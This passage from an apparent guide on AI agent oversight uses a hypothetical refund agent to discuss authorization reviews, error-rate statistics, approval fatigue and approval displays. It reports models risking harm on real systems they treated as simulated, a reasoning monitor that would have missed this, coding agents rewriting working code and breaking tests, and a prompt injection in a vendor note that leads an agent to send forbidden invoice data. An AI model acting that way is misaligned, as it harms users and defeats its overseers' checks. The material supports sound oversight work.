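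The false statement explains only part of what happened. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed the prompt. On September 9, after a closer investigation, it revised that account, saying that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed one incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed, which means its first report had also rested on an unchecked assumption.

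One monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards checks a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous conduct. It would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A check is of little use if it relies on the belief it is supposed to test. The retailer should therefore compare the agent's daily count with the bank's record rather than ask the agent how much it has paid.

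### Knowledge that resists writing down

Some of what staff know can't be recorded in a register. An experienced employee may sense from a complaint's tone that it is false, but the instruction "be suspicious of an odd tone" would convey little of that skill. The retailer can capture some of this knowledge by asking employees why they corrected a particular draft, since people often find it easier to explain one case than to state a rule.

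Bakal reports that Yahoo turned some of its internal knowledge into 87 packages of instructions for agents. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that these saved them 2.6 hours a week on average. Such estimates can be wrong. Bannon cites a study by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which software developers were 19% less productive with AI tools but thought they were 20% more productive. The Yahoo survey also doesn't show whether the agents made fewer mistakes.

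People also can't list assumptions they don't know they are making. Someone from outside the team may help uncover them, even just by asking what would have to change for the agent to lose a lot of money in a day.

### Documents that go stale

A written statement can become false without anyone noticing. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 configuration files for AI agents had never changed since they were first saved, though half of the files were less than about four months old. Zarzycki, however, found that 82% of instruction sets in popular projects had changed at least once. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) cite a check of 356 public projects, which found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed.

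Some statements are false from the start. Ghimire and Damian compared instruction files with the code they described. They estimate that only 2.2% of 41,090 statements about file and folder locations were wrong. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. The retailer's claim that an employee sees every escalated case within four hours could easily describe a goal rather than current practice, so each owner should run the check on the day the line enters the register.

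An outdated instruction can do more harm than a missing one. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code followed another. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, to add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those runs broke tests that had passed before.

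Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's general instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. This works when the code is right and the file is an old description of it. But if the file contains a security rule that the existing code breaks, the instruction could lead agents to break the rule too. The retailer should therefore keep descriptions, such as when the warehouse logs returns, apart from rules, such as never paying to a new card. If the agent sees returns arriving in the log at noon, it should report that the description may be out of date, but it should not relax the rule about cards because of anything it observes.

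### Whether instruction files help agents

Researchers have tested whether giving coding agents more tacit knowledge in writing improves their work, as it should if that knowledge is what agents lack. The results have been mostly disappointing.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 real programming tasks from 12 projects. Instruction files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, while files written by AI models lowered it by about 2 points. Both changes could be due to chance. The AI-written files also raised costs by 23%. The agents generally followed the instructions, running more tests and reading more files, but overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

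Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran 288 trials on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had made programming errors or chosen a poor design, which no fact in the file would have prevented. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect.

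One project in Khatri's trial did show a possible gain. The project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than twenty minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite about 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and took roughly a quarter less time, though it solved no more tasks. The evidence is weak, because it comes from five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. But the suite's running time, like the warehouse's evening routine, is something an agent can't easily work out for itself.

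Instructions can also make results worse. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word instruction file on four agents. Three scored within 2.5 points of their results without it, but Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file included instructions both to do exactly what the task asked and to protect against duplicate requests, which the tasks had not asked for. Codex CLI added the protection and failed tests that did not expect it. It passed every test with an unrelated file of the same length, so the drop came from the conflicting content rather than the length. Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests and had not planned the conflict. The refund agent's instructions could conflict in a similar way, for instance if it had to close cases quickly but also wait for the evening's returns.

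Other tests have been more favourable. Khatri cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made agents faster. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that rules improved coding performance, but random rules helped as much as expert-selected ones, which suggests that the knowledge in the rules wasn't the cause. These tests mainly measured how well or quickly agents programmed. None measured whether a written assumption prevents harm, and there seems to be no controlled test of assumption registers.

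*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly concludes from similar evidence that an instruction file should concentrate on unusual constraints and on rules that prevent failures a capable agent would otherwise miss. Most of the register is for people and needn't go into the agent's prompt. The refund agent needs the rule that a missing return means nothing before 9 p.m., but not the monthly forgery count.

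A rule that software can test, like the payment cap, belongs outside the prompt. Dhuri cites an experiment in which agents complied with 67.0% of rules when they only read them and 88.3% when a program outside the model checked compliance. The order system could apply the warehouse rule by holding any case that depends on a return until the evening's log is complete.

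## Reviewing the case before autonomy is widened

The refund agent still drafts refunds for an employee to pay. The retailer has mapped the agent's boundaries, written its contract, named owners and listed assumptions, and management wants to let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 itself. In a few months, management will probably ask about raising the limit to $500.

In a stage review, the company decides whether a system may move to a higher level of autonomy or wider access, based on evidence it agreed on beforehand. The decision sets what the system may do from then on, whereas an action approval covers a single action, such as a payment, while the system is running.

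### From request to decision

The retailer could run the review in five steps:

1. Someone triggers it. Customer service asks for a higher cap, or an engineer reports a change that the retailer didn't choose, such as the supplier retiring the model.
2. The finance director, who owns the risk, sets the pass mark. It states how many refunds the team will check, what counts as a wrong one and how many wrong ones are too many.
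3. The team collects the evidence. Employees decide each case before they see the agent's draft, so that the draft doesn't sway them.
4. The finance director decides, after hearing from customer service and from an engineer who did not build the agent.
5. The team records the decision, the results and the exact version of the agent that produced them.

The pass mark has to be set before anyone sees the results. People with a long queue and months of good drafts behind them who find four wrong refunds in 300 can easily think of a reason to discount each one.

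The finance director can approve the request, reject it or ask for more evidence. They can also approve it only until a set date, or approve less than the team asked for, such as a $25 cap or refunds only for customers with a year of past orders. If the results show that the agent already has too much autonomy, the review should reduce it.

The record should let someone who joins the company next year repeat the tests and see who objected. It should also set an expiry date for the approval, which otherwise stays in force until somebody remembers to question it.

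### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

The most detailed published template for such a record is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, or ACAP, which the World Economic Forum proposed in May 2026. It covers one deployment in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for supplier invoices would keep two. It has seven sections, which the retailer could fill in like this:

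| Section | What it records | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Mission, limits, escalation triggers and deployment owner | Refunds only, no advice on warranties |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | Logged-in customers in one country |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint and approver for each consequential one | Pays up to $50, escalates anything larger |
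| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical component that enforces each limit | The payment service refuses $51 |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Risk tier, tests, and thresholds for release and for more authority | 300 checked drafts, none wrong |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Warning signs, incidents and each material change | Nightly comparison with the bank's record |
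| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a new review | Finance director signs, next review in six months |

Three gates control the agent's progress. At the end of the design phase, the deployment owner and the risk owner approve drafts of sections A to E. By then, every limit on the agent's authority must have a planned enforcement point, and the team must have stated what evidence a release will require, so that the standard is set before testing begins.

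The next gate comes before live operation. The controls must work in the production system, the test results must meet the thresholds, and staff must have shown that they can pause the agent and revoke its access. The tests take place in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where nothing irreversible can happen. They should include missing information, broken tools and attacks, and allow for possible deception by the agent during evaluation. Every result must be traceable to one configuration of the agent.

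The last gate recurs for as long as the agent runs. The owners hold scheduled reviews, and they must reauthorize the agent if its scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier changes, or after incidents or drift in its behaviour. The team also repeats the original tests at intervals. Any increase in authority needs new evidence and signatures, and a person has to review each update before it takes effect.

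That list of triggers does not include a change of model. Under the playbook, the team assesses a model swap like any other improvement and sends it for re-authorization if it affects what the agent may do in practice. This leaves the judgement largely to people who want the upgrade. The retailer would do better to make every change of model a trigger, even when the permissions stay the same.

The World Economic Forum says that agents employees build for themselves, and colleagues then adopt, also need an ACAP once they connect to company systems, work across teams or take consequential actions. Before an agent is given more autonomy, the Forum wants evidence of its safety and of its value, with value measured by, for example, accuracy compared with human staff, time saved and running costs. An agent that is safe but no better than the employee it replaces should not be given more authority.

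The ACAP is a proposal, which the Forum calls an "early contribution" to a future standard. The playbook doesn't describe any company that has used it or any losses it has prevented. The ACAP also requires thresholds but doesn't say how many test cases are enough to show that an agent meets one.

### Capability sets the ceiling, risk sets the level

ExxonMobil's procedure comes from a company that has applied it to working systems. Zheng and colleagues rate each system twice on a five-point scale, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows:

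| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or return a result when called | Run one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
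| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for single actions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Decide for itself under policies that people set in advance |

A system's capability rating limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can't go above A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the autonomy level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company doesn't deploy the system and its developers have to redesign it. Reviewers judge the risk using a questionnaire and trained advisers from the company's responsible AI process, which has been running for two years. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

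One of the two examples is a system that looks after data from drilling sensors. When an engineer asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one specialist agent find the gap, another diagnose the cause from the logs and a third start a job that fills in the missing data. Each specialist reaches only C3, but the system is C4 because together the agents plan and complete work from a goal. A company that rated the specialists separately would set the ceiling one level too low.

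ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, lower its quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. Zheng and colleagues argue that the system can be allowed to act because staff can check its output against the true data, each specialist reasons in only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. The last reason is the weakest, since staff can reverse corruption only after they notice it.

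The other system advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 free-text reports to review each year. It searches records, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It is capable of C3, but ExxonMobil holds it at A2, where it can only advise. Engineers have no independent source to check its conclusions against, and interpreting a report often takes experience that nobody has written down. If they install wrong-sized equipment in a well, they can't undo the mistake. Zheng and colleagues say individual tasks could move up to A3 as automatic checks improve.

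Both decisions seem reasonable, but Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or incidents for either system, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a different level would have worked better. They also defer the question of how consistently different teams assign the levels.

The levels are too coarse to replace an authorization record. The refund agent would be at A2 while it drafts refunds. Once it pays them, with a cap as its safeguard, it would be at A3 whether the cap is $50 or $500, although each mistake could cost ten times as much under the higher cap.

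### How many clean refunds are enough

Suppose employees check n of the agent's drafts and find nothing wrong. The agent may still make mistakes that didn't happen to come up. If it gets a share p of refunds wrong, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of n correct drafts in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives:

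p ≈ 3/n

If a retailer's AI agent drafts 300 refunds without an error, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% wrong. With 3,000 error-free drafts, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At 200 drafts a day, collecting 300 would take a day and a half, and collecting 3,000 would take 15 days.

Real tests usually turn up some mistakes, and each one raises the number of cases the retailer needs:

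| Wrong refunds found | Cases needed to support 1% | Cases needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The finance director still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and can do so by comparing the agent's possible losses with the cost of checking. If an employee earns $25 an hour and spends four minutes on each refund, checking 200 a day costs about $333. If 1% of those refunds are wrong and each loses the full $50, the retailer loses $100 a day. On these figures, 300 clean drafts are enough, and waiting for 3,000 would cost more in wages than it could save.

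The retailer can't keep repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has about a 5% chance of handling a batch of 300 without an error. If the team tests ten such batches and reports only the best, the chance of reporting a clean one rises to about 40%. The result also depends on how many errors employees catch when they check the drafts. If they miss half of them, a clean batch of 300 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%.

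#### When errors are correlated

The formula treats every refund as an independent test, which it often isn't. Suppose 200 of the 300 drafts concern the same faulty kettle. An agent that handles one of them correctly will probably handle them all correctly, so those 200 drafts count as little more than one case. With the other 100, that makes about 101 separate cases, which is only enough to support an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate.

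For less extreme overlap, statisticians use a rough correction. If the cases come in groups of m, and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the number of cases that really count is about:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 300 drafts in groups of ten and r = 0.5, this comes to about 55 cases and a bound of about 5.5%.

Many mistakes can also happen at once after launch. If someone posts wording that fools the agent, a hundred people may use it the next day. No number of ordinary refunds can rule this out, because fraudsters look for cases that fail, so the daily limit has to cover that risk.

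#### When the model changes

The 300 drafts are evidence about one model with one set of instructions and tools, so the count restarts at zero when the supplier replaces the model.

If the retailer has kept 3,000 old complaints along with the correct decisions, it can run the new model on all of them overnight instead of waiting for new ones. This tests how the model judges messages that customers have already written, but a live conversation might go differently if the new model asked different questions. Engineers also tend to adjust the instructions until the saved cases pass, and those cases are then no longer a fair test. The retailer should keep some of them hidden from the engineers.

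#### When the payments get larger

A clean record on $50 refunds is weak evidence that an AI system can handle $500 ones. The larger refunds are for laptops instead of kettles, the return rules may differ, and fraudsters gain ten times as much from each success.

The pass mark also has to be stricter for large refunds. If the retailer handles 20 of them a day, checking them costs about $33 a day, while a 1% failure rate would lose $100 a day. Skipping the checks would save money only if the agent's failure rate were below about 0.33%. Showing this takes 900 cases without a failure, or 45 days of large refunds.

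The retailer can gather this evidence without giving the agent any new authority. Under its contract, the agent already passes larger cases to an employee with a proposed amount, so the retailer only has to compare those proposals with the employees' decisions.

With a limit of 200 refunds a day, raising the cap on each refund from $50 to $500 would also raise the most the agent can lose in a day from $10,000 to $100,000. The finance director has accepted only the lower figure. The retailer could replace the limit on the number of refunds with a daily limit of $10,000 on their total value.

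### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The US military has required formal review of much more dangerous kinds of autonomy since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military makes it available for operational use.

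| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this |
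| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
| Monitoring | No separate requirement | Staff can detect changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures |

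Like the first two gates of the ACAP, the two reviews cover first the plan and then the results. The acquisition official replaces the research official for the second review, but the other two officials take part in both and can compare what the weapon's developers promised with what they built.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough from those of the approved version. This list of triggers is better than most companies' because it includes changes in the weapon's circumstances as well as in the weapon itself. For the retailer, the equivalent of a new countermeasure would be fraudsters learning that software now pays the claims.

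The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. It doesn't apply to cyberweapons at all. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, and cites a department spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

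That statement is hard to interpret. Perhaps the military had few weapons of this kind, or perhaps developers kept their designs within the exemptions, in which case the rule was working even though no one used it. The public can't easily find out what has happened since. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon when a reporter asked that year.

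On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December there appears to be no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

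A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would protect troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without testers, senior officials would have little evidence on which to base their approvals.

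### The case against gates

Hegseth's main complaint about approvals is that they take too long. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his September 28, 2026, memo on weapons that defend against drones. In it, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, since a base has no protection while it waits for paperwork. The retailer's delays are less serious, but customers wait longer for their money and employees spend over 13 hours a day checking refunds that are nearly all correct.

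The best-known evidence against approvals comes from DORA, a software development research programme that now belongs to Google. Many companies require a board or a senior manager outside the team to approve each software change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on 2019 research, reports that this slows delivery and that there was no evidence of fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow process save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on the programme's earlier research, concludes that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*), partly because teams with it also took longer to restore service after a failure.

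*The New Change Management*, by the market research firm Forrester, found no correlation between sending every change to a board for approval and better availability or fewer failures. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a UK Financial Conduct Authority study of about a million software changes. The study found that boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and that some firms rejected no changes in 2019.

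A board with a high approval rate can still be useful, because teams may prepare more carefully when they know someone will look. But if it rejects nothing for a year, the firm is probably getting little for what it spends on meetings. The same could happen to stage reviews if the finance director had to hold one every week.

Heavy reviews also encourage workarounds. If a $500 refund cap needs a review and a $99 cap doesn't, the team may ask for $99 and then for several small increases. The team may also describe a new power as a bug fix, or build a second, unregistered agent. The least visible workaround is to keep the agent officially limited to drafting refunds while an employee approves every draft without reading it.

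Large batches of changes would be a particular problem for agents. If each review takes two months to arrange, the team will bring a new model, a higher cap and an extra tool to the same meeting. If losses rise afterwards, nobody will know which of the three changes caused them.

It is uncertain how far DORA's findings apply to agents. The findings are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may add approvals because their changes keep failing. They also concern software releases, which teams can often reverse within minutes, and the failures counted are those that disrupt a service. An agent that pays the wrong people could do a lot of damage without disrupting a service, so the damage would not appear in such figures.

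### Few gates, with automatic limits between them

DORA recommends keeping review, with a colleague checking each change, automated tests catching errors early, and closer scrutiny for high-risk changes. It warns against putting all changes through the same process, because reviewers then have less attention for the ones that need it. It also keeps a role for boards and senior managers in business decisions that trade speed against risk. Whether to let an agent spend ten times as much is one such decision.

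The reply to the case against gates is therefore to have few of them and place them according to what could go wrong. The retailer might sort changes like this:

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording in emails to customers | Automated tests and a colleague |
| Lower cap, or fewer refunds a day | None beforehand, since the owner makes the change and logs it |
| New model with the same permissions | Saved cases, then the finance director's approval if the results pass |
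| Higher cap, new payment method or new country | Full stage review |

Only the last row requires a meeting, perhaps two or three times a year. To discourage teams from raising the cap in small steps, the retailer can measure each increase against the cap at the last full review. If that cap was $50 and a team has since raised it to $60 under a lighter rule, going to $70 counts as a $20 increase, not a $10 one.

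Between reviews, the payment service enforces the limits without adding to anyone's queue. The limits also reduce the harm from a wrong review decision. If the finance director approves the agent too early, the retailer can lose at most $10,000 a day until someone notices, so the director can reasonably make a decision based on 300 cases instead of waiting for certainty.

Hegseth's memo has some useful ideas for preventing delays at the remaining checkpoints. It gives every approval step an owner, a deadline and an escalation route, and requires a signed explanation for each refusal. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If an approver hasn't answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's office, so a late answer is escalated rather than treated as approval. In November, Hegseth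 issued a "corrected copy" of what appears to be the same memo, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so some of these details may have changed.

The memo also tells approvers to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. For example, while the retailer collects its 900 large cases, it could let the agent pay refunds of up to $100, at most 20 a day, for one month. That would put no more than $2,000 a day at risk in these larger refunds. When the month ends, the payment service should automatically return the cap to $50 unless the finance director has signed a new approval, so that the higher limit can't become permanent because a busy or absent reviewer forgot about it.

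## Checking actions in operation and taking autonomy back

After its stage review, the refund agent pays refunds of up to $50 without approval. Larger refunds and unusual cases still go to an employee, who approves or refuses each one. The retailer has to choose which actions to refer without overloading that employee, and it needs a way to withdraw the agent's authority if the results get worse.

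### Which actions wait for a person

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. Such an agent reads logs, diagnoses faults, and may restart or resize a service. Whether it needs permission depends on what the action does and whether it happens in development, where programmers try things out, in staging, where they rehearse them, or in production, which serves customers.

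| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Refused |

In the last cell, deletion in production, the agent can't act even with approval. It may propose a deletion for a person to carry out, but a tired reviewer can't let the agent delete something by approving the request without checking it. The retailer could apply the same scheme by letting the agent look up orders and draft refunds automatically, requiring approval for payments above $50, and refusing deletion of order records. The rules for refunds could also depend on the setting, so even a $20 refund might need approval in a country where the agent has only just started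 work.

Each approval covers one exact tool call. The gateway, which carries the agent's requests to other systems, holds the request and shows the reviewer who asked for it, why, the details and a preview of the effect. It ties the approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its inputs that changes if either changes. Approval to refund $45 for a kettle therefore can't cover a $450 refund or a different order. The hash alone might not stop the agent from making the same refund twice, so the retailer should include the refund's unique reference and let each approval work only once.

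An approval can also become outdated when the facts behind it change. An employee may approve a refund at 9 a.m. because the customer has received nothing, but by 3 p.m. a colleague may have sent a replacement kettle.

The permission rules that users write themselves are much looser. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its programming agent had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a program such as Python, which can run any code, so they permit almost anything.

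Narasimha's scheme is a design, with no measurements of how well it works. It also depends on a reviewer who has the time to read.

### How many cases one person can read

Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, counting lookups and emails as well as refunds, and refers 5% of them to an employee who spends four minutes on each:

2,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 400 minutes, or about 6.7 hours

That is a full day's work for one person, after breaks. If orders double before Christmas but staffing stays the same, reading 200 cases a day will take 13.3 hours. The employee can either keep reading properly and leave 100 cases unread each day, or 500 over a five-day week, or cut the time spent on each case from four minutes to two.

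Managers are more likely to notice the backlog than rushed reviews. If the employee rushes, a person has still approved every case, and a manager looking at the totals would see productivity double. The retailer could instead refer only 2.5% of actions, which keeps the work at 6.7 hours, but the agent would then settle cases that the retailer had considered too risky for it to handle alone. That increases the agent's autonomy, so it should go through a stage review.

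Limiting the queue would be safer. Once 100 cases are waiting, the agent could tell further customers with odd cases to expect an answer the next day. Customers would be annoyed, but the delay would be visible and someone could decide whether to pay for a second reviewer.

### Whether people read what they approve

In the largest experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated checker, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

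The testers stopped only six commands that the checker would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053.

Anthropic makes the checker and published these figures when it made automatic checking the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at stake. People who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

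Other research suggests that people defer to AI much less readily when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people deferred too readily to an AI system and four in which they didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Excessive deference was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real work. Judges often disagree with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed such recommendations 70% of the time. An engineer guarding their own database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

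Data from real use are still not encouraging. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this proves little alone, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People seem to engage more when asked about the aim of the work than about a single command, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

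*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not explain what would happen. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorizes whatever the script contains.

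People also check less as tasks get harder. Anthropic's February study, which found that experienced users approve less and interrupt more, also covered agents that other companies run on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but mistakes are also hardest to spot in those tasks.

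### Fewer prompts

Asking people less often is the obvious remedy for fatigue, and Yan (2026) tested one way of doing it in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

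The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but gave the weakest protection. Participants who set them let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, or 60%, compared with about 40% for people who approved each action and about 46% for the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions themselves.

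Yan can't say exactly why, because the three designs differed in several ways. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show the fatigue that Anthropic measured. Even so, the retailer can't assume that a reviewer who sees half as many cases will judge each one better. The gain from fewer prompts has to come from software deciding the other cases correctly, which an "ask" rule can't do because it leaves the decision to a person.

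The model also performed very differently in the two experiments. Anthropic's checker missed 11% of obviously dangerous commands, while Yan's let through nearly half of the actions that merely went beyond the user's request. Paying the wrong customer $45 is closer to the second kind of mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Better explanations

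Some requests look harmless because the reviewer sees only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient, the tool and the file name are all fine, and the reviewer cannot see that the contents are forbidden.

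Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
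| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display quotes the user's instruction and states the combined effect in one sentence, such as "The attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor." These facts come from a record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account. Reviewers can check the sentence by opening the events behind it.

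Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information brought a further adjusted gain of 7.9 points, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad refund in a hundred. The fuller displays also took twice as long to read as the short description, so better explanations add to the reviewer's work unless the retailer refers fewer cases.

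For refunds, the display could show that the agent proposes refunding $140 for a coffee machine, that the only evidence is a photo, and that the customer has made three similar claims since June. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An employee who refuses a refund because the photo looks forged may also want to stop the agent from accepting photos from that customer.

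### Planted cases, rotation and software limits

The retailer can measure how carefully its own reviewer reads by slipping in test cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. It can set these up so that approving one never moves money. Two test cases a day would add up to 40 in 20 working days. If the reviewer caught 30 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 60% and 86%. The retailer also needs this rate because the error rates it calculated in the stage review depend on how many mistakes its checkers notice.

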